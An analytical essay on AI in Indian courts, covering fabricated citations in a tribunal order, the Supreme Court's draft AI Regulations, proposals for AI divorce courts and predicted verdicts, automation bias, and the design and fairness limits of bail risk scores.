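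| Citation in the tribunal's order | What the Supreme Court found | Simplest check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate | No such citation | Search for the citation |
| V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications | No such citation | Search for the citation |
| Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India | No such citation | Search for the citation |
| State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure | The citation belongs to a different case, and the paragraph is invented | Compare the names of the parties |
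| Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India | Real citation, invented paragraph | Open the judgment and look for the paragraph |
| Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty | Real citation, invented paragraph | Open the judgment and look for the paragraph |

The bank stated in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited these judgments and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. Rules that apply only to advocates would therefore not have covered this case. *When AI enters courtroom, justice must remain human* (Singh, 2026), a newspaper column about the ruling, instead blamed lawyers who had used AI without verification.

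The Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' decisions. It held that a ruling based on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", and that any amount of it, however small, invalidates a ruling whether or not it affected the result. The judgment doesn't discuss the High Court's reasoning in the Andhra Pradesh case, but its holding is incompatible with that reasoning.

The strict rule is easy to apply and gives every judge a strong reason to check, but it can be hard on people who did nothing wrong. The bank said it had no part in the fabrication, and the appellate tribunal had recorded that the debt and the default were not denied. Twenty-two months after winning, the bank had to have its case decided again, although the Supreme Court asked the tribunal to do so within two weeks if possible. The rule also gives any losing party a reason to search a judgment for one bad citation.

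### Catching an invented passage

In a subtler error, the case and the passage are both genuine but don't support the point. Opening the judgment and finding the paragraph won't expose it. Only a person who reads the passage in context and understands the argument will reliably notice it.

In an English case that the Andhra Pradesh High Court quoted in its own order, a claimant and his solicitor put 45 citations before a court in London. Eighteen of the cases did not exist. A database search would have found the other 27, but many of them did not contain the quoted words or did not support the argument.

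People who check citations also make mistakes. In another English case in the same order, the solicitors' regulator listed 27 authorities that it couldn't trace, but the judge thought it had wrongly criticised two of them. In one, the appellant had only added an "e" to the name Osborn. A program that requires an exact match would reject real cases over spelling mistakes, so it should send doubtful ones to a person.

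A second reviewer does not always catch these errors. In its July judgment, the Supreme Court of India recounts how a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons, a large British firm, accepted a statutory quotation that the firm's AI program had made up. The supervising partners missed it. When the court asked about the text, the firm sent an explanation that the software had also helped to write. In Mumbai, likewise, a whole appellate tribunal had reviewed the order. Reviewers tend to check whether the argument is sound, and a fabricated quotation usually makes it look sounder.

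There is little public evidence on how often AI research tools fail on Indian law. The best-known test is American. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 paper by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, tested commercial research tools connected to databases of real law on more than 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of them, meaning that the answer was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. GPT-4, which was not connected to a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. Models have improved a great deal since, so current rates are probably lower.

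Even a low error rate is a problem under the "iota" rule. Suppose a tool gets 2% of its citations wrong and a judge uses it for an order with 20 citations. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. About one order in three would then contain at least one false citation and, if nobody checked, would be liable to be set aside. At an error rate of 1%, about 18% of orders would still contain one.

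False citations already reach Indian courts in large numbers, many of them from lawyers and litigants. Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* reports that the Supreme Court said in March 2026 that the problem had reached epidemic proportions in India and worldwide. According to LatestLaws' *SC examines alleged AI fabricated citations in high value insolvency case*, one party accused a hotel company's promoter of citing more than 100 non-existent judgments in a single filing. Thyagarajan, in *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments*, describes an advocate who tried to blame his clients for a compilation of doubtful judgments.

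One solution is to keep AI away from precedents. The Supreme Court's July judgment describes Garfield Law, an AI-driven firm that the solicitors' regulator in England approved in 2025. Its system cannot propose case law, because the regulator considers that a high-risk area for language models. This limit is sensible for a firm that recovers unpaid bills, but it would be less useful for judges, because much of AI's appeal to them is that it can find precedents.

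### The duty to verify, and its exceptions

Regulation 8(3) of the Supreme Court of India's draft treats every AI output as advisory and requires reasonable care to verify it before use. It makes two exceptions to this verification requirement. The officer responsible for using a tool may waive verification by recording the reasons in writing. A tool that a court uses only for administrative work needs no case-by-case verification once the AI Secretariat, the office that supports each court's AI Committee, has certified it as reliable.

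The power to waive verification is too wide. It isn't limited to administrative work or emergencies, so on its face a judge could note that the database was down and cite four precedents from a chatbot. Regulation 8(1) would still prevent the judge from using the hallucination as an excuse, and since July the order would be liable to be set aside. A permission that leads to a void judgment seems to benefit no one. The draft came out a month before the July ruling, and the final version should limit this exception to outputs that can't affect anyone's rights.

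The exception for certified tools makes more sense, since nobody wants an officer to recalculate every court fee. But the draft does not define "established reliability" and sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. Regulation 36 allows a court to test a tool in isolation before using it but doesn't require this. Once the tool is in use, the draft relies on yearly audits and on officers to report errors, but an officer who no longer checks the outputs will notice few of them. If courts receive roughly 24 million filings a year, a defect checker that is wrong 1% of the time would mishandle about 240,000 of them annually.

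Random sampling would fix much of this with little work, by basing the certificate on an estimated error rate. If staff check 300 outputs chosen at random and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. They could repeat the check every few months, and separately for each language, because a program that works well in Hindi may do badly in Odia.

Checking can use up the time that AI saves on some tasks. Suppose a judge needs an hour to research a point by hand, and a tool produces an answer in ten minutes. If the answer has six citations and each takes five minutes to open and read, the total is 40 minutes and the judge saves 20. With 20 citations, the total is 110 minutes, which is 50 minutes longer than doing the research by hand. Longer answers take longer to check, so a good research tool for judges would offer three relevant precedents and the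 exact paragraphs.

Part of the work is easy to automate, because ordinary software can compare a citation with an official register without a language model. Singh proposes that every AI-assisted citation carry a verification trail with the case number, court, date, official citation and source. This would deal with invented cases. The trail should also include the paragraph number and a link to the text, so that readers can check a quotation in seconds and spot invented passages.

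In the July judgment, the court said that courts trust lawyers to cite real precedents and that having to verify each one themselves would be a hardship. The draft would create an AI Content Verification Authority to set standards and run tools for checking AI-generated material. If every AI-assisted petition had to go through a central office, this could easily cause new delays. The authority would do better to give every court and lawyer free access to the same citation checker.

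### Two hard cases

Regulation 19 permits AI "document summarisation", which sounds routine. A judge might have a 400-page file on a man accused of robbery, and the AI summary might correctly state that two witnesses identified him but leave out page 312, where one of them withdrew the identification.

An officer who checks each sentence of the summary against the file will find every sentence correct. To discover the omission, the officer would have to read the whole file and look for what is missing, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Regulation 8(3) requires care over "accuracy", which doesn't clearly cover completeness. The exception for certified tools should not apply, because the summary helps the judge apply law to facts, but the officer's power to dispense with verification would apply.

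The harm an omission does depends on how the judge uses the summary. It matters little if the judge only wants to estimate how long the hearing will last. But a judge who uses the summary to decide whether the man committed the robbery in effect sees only the evidence it includes. A safer tool would index every statement by each witness, with page numbers, and leave the judge to read them. The defence lawyer is unlikely to overlook page 312, so the court could also show the summary to both sides.

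The second case is preparing a hearing list, which is administrative by definition and one of Chandrachud's own examples of boring work. Suppose a High Court uses a program that ranks cases by age and readiness for hearing. A prisoner applies for bail. His application is two days old and the police have not yet replied, so the program puts it near the bottom, and a judge hears it three weeks later and grants it. No one applied law to facts in the meantime, but the man would have left prison 21 days earlier if his application had come first.

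Regulation 12 of the draft requires human review where a use of AI carries a higher risk to personal liberty, but Regulation 8(3) lets a certified administrative tool run without anyone verifying each output. A listing program is the obvious candidate for certification. The two regulations could be read together, so that a tool loses the exemption when it handles bail applications, but the final text should make this explicit.

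People who prepare lists by hand also delay bail applications, sometimes through carelessness and sometimes because a lawyer knows whom to ask. A program with a published ranking rule might well be fairer, and it would leave a record that an auditor can examine. But the ranking alone shouldn't decide how long someone waits for a bail hearing. A court could set a maximum wait for bail applications, list each one automatically when the time is up, and alert a named officer if the program tries to move it.

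Regulation 20 of the draft would also prohibit any use of AI to predict the conduct of lawyers, parties or witnesses. This would rule out a program that predicts which lawyers will ask for an adjournment, though such predictions could prevent many wasted hearings. A listing program may still use facts such as whether the police have filed their reply or whether the prison has arranged transport. If the police have not replied to a bail application, the court should press them to do so rather than move the prisoner down the list.

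## First test: a human judge decides

A court can meet part of the requirement that "a human being decides and signs" without meeting all of it. A judge can sign an order that software wrote, with or without reviewing it first. A stricter requirement is that the judge reach a conclusion without relying on the software's answer and give the actual reasons for it. Chandrachud wants both the decision and the reasons to be the judge's own, so signing a carefully checked draft would not satisfy him.

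| How the judge works | Signs | Reviews the AI's work | Reaches own conclusion | Gives own reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a batch of AI orders unread | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checks an AI draft against the file, finds no fault and signs | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Sees a predicted verdict, hears the parties, writes the order | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Probably |
| Decides, then asks AI for reasons that support the result | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | No |
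| Decides, dictates the reasons, lets AI tidy the text and corrects it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A judge can be the "human in the loop", the usual phrase for human control over AI, and still start from the machine's answer, because the phrase covers only signing and reviewing. The draft Regulations define it as mandatory human review, supervision and verification of an output, with a person making the final decision and bearing the responsibility.

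Chandrachud objected to copied reasoning before language models were common. In *Union Public Service Commission v. Bibhu Prasad Sarangi* (2021), he criticised a High Court for copying much of its judgment from the tribunal below. He called reasons the soul of a judicial decision and thought the pasted text gave only a veneer of reasoning. The copied text did not show the parties how the High Court's judges had weighed the dispute, even if they agreed with all of it.

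### The argument for a human decision

Prokerala reports the reasons he gave at the summit, which amount to three premises:

1. A losing party must be able to challenge the reasons on appeal.
2. Someone must answer for the decision.
3. The Constitution gives the duty of deciding to judges.

None of them depends on language models being bad at law, which is just as well, because the models keep getting better at it.

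The need for appeals is a weaker reason for requiring a human judge than it seems, because an appeal court reads a written order and can read a machine's as closely as a judge's. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but the same is true of people. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a mock war-crimes appeal. The defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics strongly affected the results, but the judges' written reasons didn't mention them.

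Appeals are a different reason to want human judges, because a second court is useful only if it can notice what the first one missed. If trial judges get one case in ten wrong, every loser appeals, and the appeal court misses a fifth of the errors, 2% of cases end wrongly. But if both courts rely on the same model, the appeal court will tend to miss the errors that the trial court made. If it misses nine in ten of them, 9% of cases end wrongly, which is almost as many as without an appeal.

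The need for someone to answer for a decision is a reason to require a judge's signature, and probably a real review. High Courts can discipline district judges but not software. But it is unfair to blame a person who had no real chance of catching the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. A judge with 100 AI drafts to sign by evening would be in that position. People can also answer for work they didn't originate, as ministers do for letters their officials draft, so the need for someone to answer doesn't show that judges must reach their own conclusions.

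The requirement that a human judge decide has a constitutional basis. Judges of the Supreme Court and the High Courts swear to perform their duties "to the best of my ability, knowledge and judgment". In *Gullapalli Nageswara Rao* (1959), a dispute over the nationalisation of bus routes, one official heard the objections and the chief minister decided on them. The Supreme Court held that a hearing becomes an empty formality if one person hears and another decides. The same problem arises when a judge listens to two hours of argument and then adopts a result that a model produced from the file, because the oral argument played no part in producing that result.

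This argument rests on current Indian law, which can change. Drivers already settle traffic fines online without a hearing. But there is a good reason for people to keep the duty even if models become better lawyers than judges. A single model used in every courtroom would repeat its mistakes everywhere, whereas a bad judge harms only the people in that judge's court. Whoever trained the model would have more influence over outcomes than any judge has, and could shift thousands of rulings overnight with an update that no one had argued about or could appeal. This worry is plausible because the central government funds the eCourts project and is also one of the country's biggest litigants.

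### How the draft Regulations treat AI advice

Regulation 4 of the Supreme Court of India's draft comes close to Chandrachud's test. It requires AI to remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", limits it to assisting, and reserves the authority to determine law, fact and justice for judicial officers. Regulation 5 keeps the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct, an international code from 2002, in force alongside the new rules. Those principles require judges to decide cases on their own assessment of the facts, free of extraneous influence. Together, the two regulations seem to require the judge to reach an independent conclusion.

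Regulation 20, which contains the absolute prohibitions, is more loosely worded. It forbids any judicial outcome, including a finding of fact or law, that a court reaches "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone" or "solely" on the basis of AI-generated material. It is unclear how much a judge must add before a decision stops being the algorithm's alone. The definition of "algorithmic decision-making" makes this worse because it includes using an output in part, merely to inform a decision. A judge who reads one AI memo among many documents is therefore already engaged in it.

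The word "solely" may cover more than the drafters intended. A judge who reads only an AI summary of a file, thinks hard about it and writes every word of the order has still decided solely on the basis of AI-generated information. The ban would apply, and no chief justice could relax it. That would be a good result, since a summary can leave out a crucial page, but the final text should state explicitly that the ban covers such cases.

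The next clause forbids AI to perform "the function of adjudication or sentencing" without a human in the loop, which implies that it may do so with one. The output is advisory and must undergo "independent judicial evaluation". Such tools are clearly part of the plan, because the draft directs a committee of the Apex Body to develop and deploy AI that assists in adjudication.

Whether the judge decides the sentence depends largely on what the judge evaluates. In a theft case, a program might propose four years in prison. If the judge asks whether four years is reasonable, the answer may well be yes, but it might also have been yes for two years or five, so the program has picked the sentence from a range the judge finds acceptable. A judge who works out what sentence the case deserves before looking at the proposal has picked the sentence, though both approaches involve evaluating the output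 independently in some sense. Regulation 40 doesn't settle the matter, because it gives the officer who supervises an AI system full discretion to accept, modify or reject its output, which describes someone reacting to a proposal.

A one-sentence rule would fix most of this by requiring a judge to record a provisional conclusion before seeing any AI output on the merits. A few handwritten lines would be enough.

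Regulation 8(1) makes the officer who decides with AI's help "exclusively" accountable, and bars that officer from blaming the software for a "palpably" wrong, illegal or harmful decision. The word "palpably" is odd because it might leave room to blame the software for subtle mistakes, which are the kind AI will mostly cause. The regulation also specifies no consequences. *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations*, by Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R of the Alternative Law Forum, criticises the draft's accountability provisions for undefined consequences and excessive discretion.

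### Justice Bagchi's divorce courts

Justice Joymalya Bagchi's proposals of 21 November 2026 are a much harder test of the rule than sentencing software is. He wanted AI courts to handle divorces by mutual consent, which Roy quotes him as calling "completely non-adjudicatory exercises" that waste human resources. He also wanted requests for an early hearing "completely taken away from the human agency". In disputes over bounced cheques, land acquisition and the recovery of commercial debts, he suggested giving judges an AI-generated verdict before the lawyers begin and letting "the argument start from there".

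According to Kumar (2026), in *AI Can Handle Divorce Cases, SC Judge Makes an Interesting Proposal*, Bagchi also cautioned that India needs "AI-assisted adjudication and not AI-driven adjudication". Jagran reports him as saying that AI may come into the court but should not sit in the judge's chair. This fits his view in January, reported in Lokmat Times' *Tech can assist the justice system but can never replace justice itself* (2026), that AI research tools do not dilute the human element of adjudication.

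Bagchi probably sees no conflict between the caution and the AI divorce courts, though the two seem to contradict each other. If a divorce by consent involves no adjudication, an AI that grants one isn't deciding a case in a judge's place. The proposal therefore depends on whether such divorces really involve no adjudication.

Under section 13B of the Hindu Marriage Act, a couple must have lived apart for at least a year, have been unable to live together, and have agreed to end the marriage. They file a joint petition and normally return after six months to confirm it. Before granting a divorce, the court must hear them, make whatever inquiry it thinks fit and find that their statements are true. Section 23 also requires it to find that nobody obtained the consent by force, fraud or undue influence. In *Amardeep Singh v. Harveen Kaur* (2017), the Supreme Court allowed judges to waive the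 six-month wait, but only after considering factors such as whether the couple have genuinely settled custody and maintenance and whether any chance of reconciliation remains.

In *Sureshta Devi v. Om Prakash* (1991), a couple filed a joint petition for divorce, and the wife gave a statement in court supporting it. At that point, the case looked on paper like the kind Bagchi wants to automate. A week later, she told the court that her husband had pressured and threatened her into giving the statement and had not let her see her relatives. The Supreme Court held that either spouse can withdraw consent at any time before the decree.

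The draft also conflicts with his view, because its definition of an adjudicatory function covers decisions about a person's status, which a divorce changes. A divorce decree granted by an AI alone would break Regulation 20, so no High Court could try the idea even as an experiment.

Bagchi has a point about how judges do this work today. Most of these couples really do agree, and a judge who asks a wife in front of her husband whether she consents will learn very little from her answer. An hour-long chatbot conversation with each spouse separately, in their own language, might reveal more. But even a more intelligent model could not detect who else was in the room. A frightened woman answering questions on her phone may have her husband beside her, telling her what to type. Letting people use the court at home at any hour is convenient, but it also removes the protection that a trip to court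 can offer.

A more limited version would keep most of the benefit. Software could check the dates and documents, flag any settlement that doesn't mention the children, and arrange the hearing. Each spouse could then speak privately to a judge from a court building or a legal aid office. The judge would grant or refuse the decree, so this version would pass Chandrachud's first test. At 15 minutes per couple, one judge could hear 20 couples in a five-hour day.

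### Early hearings and predicted verdicts

The proposal for early-hearing requests has a better chance of passing this test. Scheduling is administrative work under the draft, though a court could argue that disposing of an application is adjudicatory. Bagchi suggested that the tool weigh how long a case has been pending, how long such a case should take, the age of those involved and whether the case concerns women. These factors are sensible for routine scheduling, but people ask for an early hearing because their circumstances are unusual. For example, a 35-year-old with terminal cancer whose case is three months old would score badly on both age and time pending.

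A court could let the software grant requests but leave every refusal to a person. Each case that moves up the list pushes others down, so the court would also have to cap the number of automatic grants. This arrangement would still spare judges the easy requests while having a person decide for those with the most to lose.

A proviso to Regulation 16 bars the use of AI for "dispute-outcome prediction", which seems to rule out Bagchi's idea altogether. Because the proviso is one of the draft's general principles, a chief justice could not grant an exemption that violates it. But a prohibited prediction differs little from permitted advice. Whether a program forecasts that the bank will win or recommends that it should, a judge who sees the output before the hearing starts from the same place, and a supplier could turn one product into the other by changing a heading.

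Starting numbers affect judges' decisions even when the numbers are worthless. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 US federal magistrate judges how much to award an injured man. Some first ruled on a motion that the claim was worth less than the $75,000 minimum for a federal court, which was plainly untrue given his injuries. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, and the others $1,249,000. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of three gave about five months, and those who rolled nine gave about eight.

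A predicted verdict would be a far more persuasive starting point than a pair of dice. If the predictions were usually right, they might make judges more accurate. For example, if a predictor were right in 90% of cases and judges in 85%, judges who always deferred to it would be right more often on average. So the case against predicted verdicts has to rest on something other than average accuracy.

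The party the software predicts will lose must persuade the judge to abandon a conclusion, while the other side only has to defend it. Neither the law nor the burden of proof justifies this. A second problem builds up over time, because models are trained on past judgments, judges follow their predictions, and the resulting judgments are used to train the next model. In land acquisition, owners often argue that earlier awards were too low because the recorded sale prices understated what buyers paid. A model trained on those awards would predict another low one.

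Predictions could do more good outside the courtroom, where the judge wouldn't see them. Two companies may settle a debt dispute sooner if both know how such cases usually end.

### Chief Justice Surya Kant and his colleagues

In a year of speeches, Surya Kant has argued, much like Chandrachud, that courts should use AI tools but people should make the decisions. In December 2025 he said that technology should amplify human judgment and not replace it, according to News On AIR's *CJI Surya Kant Says Technology Must Not Replace Human Judgment* (2025). In Karlsruhe in August 2026 he told German judges that AI may augment judicial reasoning but "cannot substitute judicial conscience", as The New Indian Express' *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience* (2026) reports.

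He made his most precise statement in Moscow in June. He accepted AI for organising information, translation, transcripts and administration, but said that it "cannot determine outcomes, assess witness credibility, evaluate evidence or exercise judicial discretion". The Pioneer's *Justice must remain a human endeavour* (2026) adds that he saw this distinction reflected in the draft Regulations. The draft is more permissive. It bans AI from scoring the credibility of witnesses, but does not clearly stop a program from evaluating evidence to advise a judge, provided that the judge evaluates the result. If the Chief Justice wants the rule he described in Moscow, the drafters need to add it.

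His remarks on prediction have varied in emphasis. In a March speech covered by Rediff's *AI in Judiciary* (2026), he included predictive analysis of disputes among the benefits of AI. In London in June, he warned against letting technology predict the outcome of mediation, according to Choudhury's *AI can assist mediation but can never replace a human mediator* (2026). The two remarks may be compatible, because predicting delays across thousands of cases is different from predicting who will win one of them.

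He came closest in April to requiring judges to reach their own conclusions. According to Rediff's *CJI Urges Caution On AI In Judiciary, Emphasises Human Element* (2026), he urged judges to ensure that "the judge within you remains independent" and that the tools do not influence it. A more workable reading is that AI may influence what a judge knows but should not tell the judge what to conclude, since any useful tool has some influence, which makes the literal reading impossible to follow.

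Like Bagchi, Justice Manmohan of the Supreme Court wants AI to do more. He said in November 2025 that it could decide traffic and cheque-bounce cases, which would resolve over 60% of litigation, according to The Free Press Journal. At the same event he denied wanting robotic judges, as the title of LiveLaw's *Using AI In Judiciary Is Not About Creating Robotic Judges* indicates. Chandrachud made a suggestion about cheque cases a week later. All three made bold proposals for petty cases while giving a general assurance that humans would stay in charge. But even a petty case requires a finding, such as whether the driver ran the red light or the borrower wrote the cheque, and if AI makes that finding, a human is no longer in charge of it.

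The Delhi High Court has held that a chatbot's answers cannot be the basis for deciding legal or factual issues, according to the *India AI Justice Atlas* from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The case was a dispute between the shoe designer Christian Louboutin and a rival seller. Louboutin's lawyers had offered ChatGPT's answers as support for the brand's reputation, so the court was rejecting AI as evidence as well as AI as a decision-maker.

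### Language models as judges

Researchers have begun to compare models with real judges on the same cases. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, on the mock war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 federal judges. Four versions of the case varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges had responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and hardly responded to sympathy, as law students had done. The researchers tried to prompt it into behaving more like the judges and failed.

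Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The question was which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, and the judges gave it 52% of the time.

These results rule out one argument for human judges, that machines can't apply the law. But in both cases the facts were settled and the file contained everything relevant. An Indian trial judge spends much of the day finding out what happened from witnesses who contradict each other and documents that may be forged, and neither experiment tested that.

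The judges' departures from the law are also hard to assess from a score of 52% alone, because some may have been mistakes or bias and others mercy. In September 2024 Chandrachud led a Supreme Court bench in the case of Atul Kumar, a student from a poor Dalit family who had won a place at an Indian Institute of Technology and lost it because he missed the deadline for paying a fee of 17,500 rupees. A judge who followed the rules as strictly as GPT-5 would have ruled against him, but the court used its constitutional power to do "complete justice" and ordered the institute to admit him.

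One could instruct a model to make exceptions for hardship, and it might make them more evenly than judges do, including for students who never find a lawyer to take their case to Delhi. But someone would have to decide how much hardship justifies an exception, and the instruction would apply to every case at once, which is closer to legislating than to judging. Parliament or the judges in open court should make that decision, not the people who write a model's instructions.

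### Over-reliance and the two-minute judge

Judges who keep the decision but receive AI advice may stop checking that advice. AI does help with legal work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues with 127 law students, found large productivity gains on most of six legal tasks. But wrong advice from AI can weaken a person's own judgment.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. All of the radiologists could see the scan itself, which contained the information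 they needed to classify it correctly.

Unlike a radiologist, a judge hears from two lawyers who have read the same file, and the one whose client would lose from an error has a strong reason to point it out. This protects against over-reliance on the software only if the lawyers know what output the judge received. Judges also don't defer to machines automatically, and American judges often override the risk scores they receive. Courts can therefore reduce the risk of over-reliance, but a rule that only requires review does little.

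A judge might be given a 12-page AI draft in a cheque case, with correct law, accurate facts and clear reasoning. If she looks at it for two minutes, agrees and signs, she can't have read it all, because reading its 4,000 words at 250 words a minute takes about 16 minutes.

The losing party can appeal, and the appeal will fail because the order is sound. The judge has signed the order and will answer for it. Two of the three premises behind Chandrachud's test are satisfied, and the outcome is right, but the judge did not decide the case herself. The borrower argued it to her, and the AI decided it. And if she signs 2,000 such drafts in a year and 2% are wrong, 40 people lose a case they should have won, with orders that look as authoritative as the rest.

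The same complaint applies to a judge who signs a law clerk's draft after two minutes, and that judge should also fail Chandrachud's test. AI makes the habit more tempting because a program can write hundreds of drafts a day, while a clerk can write perhaps one good one. Indian High Courts commonly assess district judges partly by the number of cases they dispose of, so a judge who signs quickly may receive a better assessment.

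Two minutes may be enough to review a draft, however, if the judge heard the arguments, made up her mind and told the lawyers the result and her main reasons before the program wrote it. She then only has to confirm that the draft matches what she said. The time she spends matters less than whether she could have given the result and the reasons before she opened the draft. Many Indian judges already dictate their orders in open court with the lawyers listening. If AI transcribes the dictation and the judge corrects the text, everyone present knows that the reasons are hers.

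### Inconsistent human judges

Defenders of AI judges can reply that this idealises human judges. The outcome of a case often depends on who hears it. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that Colombian asylum seekers in the same Miami court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. A single model would at least treat these applicants alike.

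The objection is a good one, and appeals only partly answer it because many people can't afford them. But consistency is only worth having if the answer is good. A model that wrongly refused every Colombian applicant would be perfectly consistent. When judges differ, the disagreement shows that something is wrong and a higher court can settle the point, but a uniform mistake produces no disagreement to reveal it. Models may not be very consistent either. Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, found that their legal conclusions can change with the phrasing of the question.

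Courts can also use AI to make judges more consistent without letting it decide. A judge could write down a provisional sentence, and software could then show her the sentences in 200 similar cases. If hers was longer than 190 of them, she could reconsider it or explain what made this case worse, and an appeal court could read her explanation. She would see the comparison only after forming a view, so it would be a check rather than a starting point. The draft permits AI tools that assess court performance, and this software would show past sentences, not make a prediction.

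Justice N.V. Anjaria of the Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in September 2026. IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026) reports his view that AI can reveal patterns across hundreds of cases that people would miss, but cannot decide what should happen in any one case. In Miami, such a tool would have exposed the gap between the two judges within months, but someone would still have had to work out which judge was wrong, or whether both were.

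## Second test: no probability scores where liberty is at stake

Chandrachud's second test, as Jha reports it, would keep AI probability scores out of decisions about personal liberty, especially bail. American courts have used such scores for years, and the evidence suggests that India would lose little by banning them, because they have rarely improved results when given to real judges. Indian judges already jail people over predictions, so the common argument that courts shouldn't do so is a weaker reason for the ban.

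### Bail and undertrials

Article 21 of the Constitution allows the state to take away a person's liberty only through a procedure laid down by law. Since *Maneka Gandhi v. Union of India* (1978), the Supreme Court has required that procedure to be fair, just and reasonable. The Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita (BNSS), the 2023 criminal procedure code in force since July 2024, sets the procedure for bail. People accused of less serious, "bailable" offences have a right to bail, while the court decides for other offences. Section 480 governs magistrates, who generally can't release someone they reasonably believe guilty of an offence punishable with death or life imprisonment, with exceptions for women, children and the sick. Section 483 gives wider powers to the High Courts and to the Sessions Courts, the senior criminal courts of a district.

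In deciding bail, judges mainly ask whether the accused is likely to flee, tamper with evidence or pressure witnesses. They also weigh the seriousness of the charge, the strength of the evidence and any criminal record. Some statutes explicitly require a prediction. If the prosecutor opposes bail in a money-laundering case or a serious drug case, the judge can grant it only with reasonable grounds to believe that the accused is not guilty and is unlikely to commit an offence while on bail.

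The Supreme Court has said for decades that bail is the rule and jail the exception, but lower courts rarely act on it, according to *Overcrowded & unconvicted* (Siddhu, 2026). At the end of 2024 India held 371,440 undertrials, the Daily Excelsior reports. According to The News Minute, they made up 73% of all prisoners, in prisons that were 13% over capacity. Two in three undertrials belonged to the Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes or Other Backward Classes, the official categories for historically disadvantaged communities. About 1.5 million undertrials got out on bail during the year, so a bail tool in general use would affect far more people than are in prison at any one time.

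### How a risk score works

To build a risk score, a developer starts with people whom courts released in the past and records what the court knew about each person at the time and whether that person later came to court. A statistical method then estimates how strongly each fact is associated with a missed court date. The developer uses these estimates to assign points to each fact, and a person's total places them in a category such as low, medium or high risk.

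Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is based on a person's age and eight facts about criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. For the missed-court score, a pending case, an earlier conviction, and a missed court date more than two years old each add one point, while a single missed date in the past two years adds two. A man with a pending case and one recent missed date has three points, which converts to a 4 on the six-point scale. A local table then turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release without payment or cash bail.

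*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, finds that most of the tools in use rely on older statistical methods rather than advanced AI. Their accuracy is moderate. Given two randomly chosen people, one who will miss court or reoffend and one who won't, the common American pretrial tools give the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

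The data also have gaps that a better formula can't fix. Developers have outcomes only for people who were released, because nobody knows whether those kept in jail would have returned to court. A missed date also doesn't always mean flight, since a labourer who couldn't afford the bus fare and a man who has left the country both fail to appear. In India, two of the three main questions in a bail hearing concern evidence and witnesses. Court files show reasonably well who missed a hearing, but a witness whom the accused has frightened into silence will seldom tell the court. An Indian score would therefore probably measure missed dates and rearrests well, but interference with evidence and witnesses badly or not at all.

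The cut-off between risk categories is a policy choice. A court could call a 20% chance of absconding high risk, or require 45%. A lower cut-off catches more of the people who would abscond, but it also flags more of those who would have returned to court. Statistics can show how many people fall on each side, but someone has to decide how many unnecessary detentions are acceptable to prevent one person from absconding.

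### Why a score can't be fair in every sense

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 accused people would abscond if released. A tool flags 70 of them as high risk, along with 180 of the 900 who would return. Of the 250 people flagged, 180, or 72%, would have returned, even though the tool identified 70% of the absconders and wrongly flagged only 20% of the others.

In a second group of 1,000 people, 200 would abscond. The tool has the same error rates here, so it flags 140 of the 200 and 160 of the other 800.

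| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who would abscond | 100 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Absconders the tool flags | 70 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Others the tool flags | 180 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Total flagged | 250 | 300 |
| Flagged people who would abscond | 28% | 47% |

The tool makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but its "high risk" label is less often right in the first group, where it is correct only 28% of the time. A judge who treats every "high risk" label alike will be too harsh on that group.

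The developer could try to make the label equally reliable, so that 47% of flags are right in both groups. If the tool still catches 70% of absconders, it can wrongly flag only 80 of the 900 people in the first group who would return. That is 9%, against 20% in the second group. A person in the second group who would attend every hearing therefore has more than twice the risk of a wrong flag as a similar person in the first.

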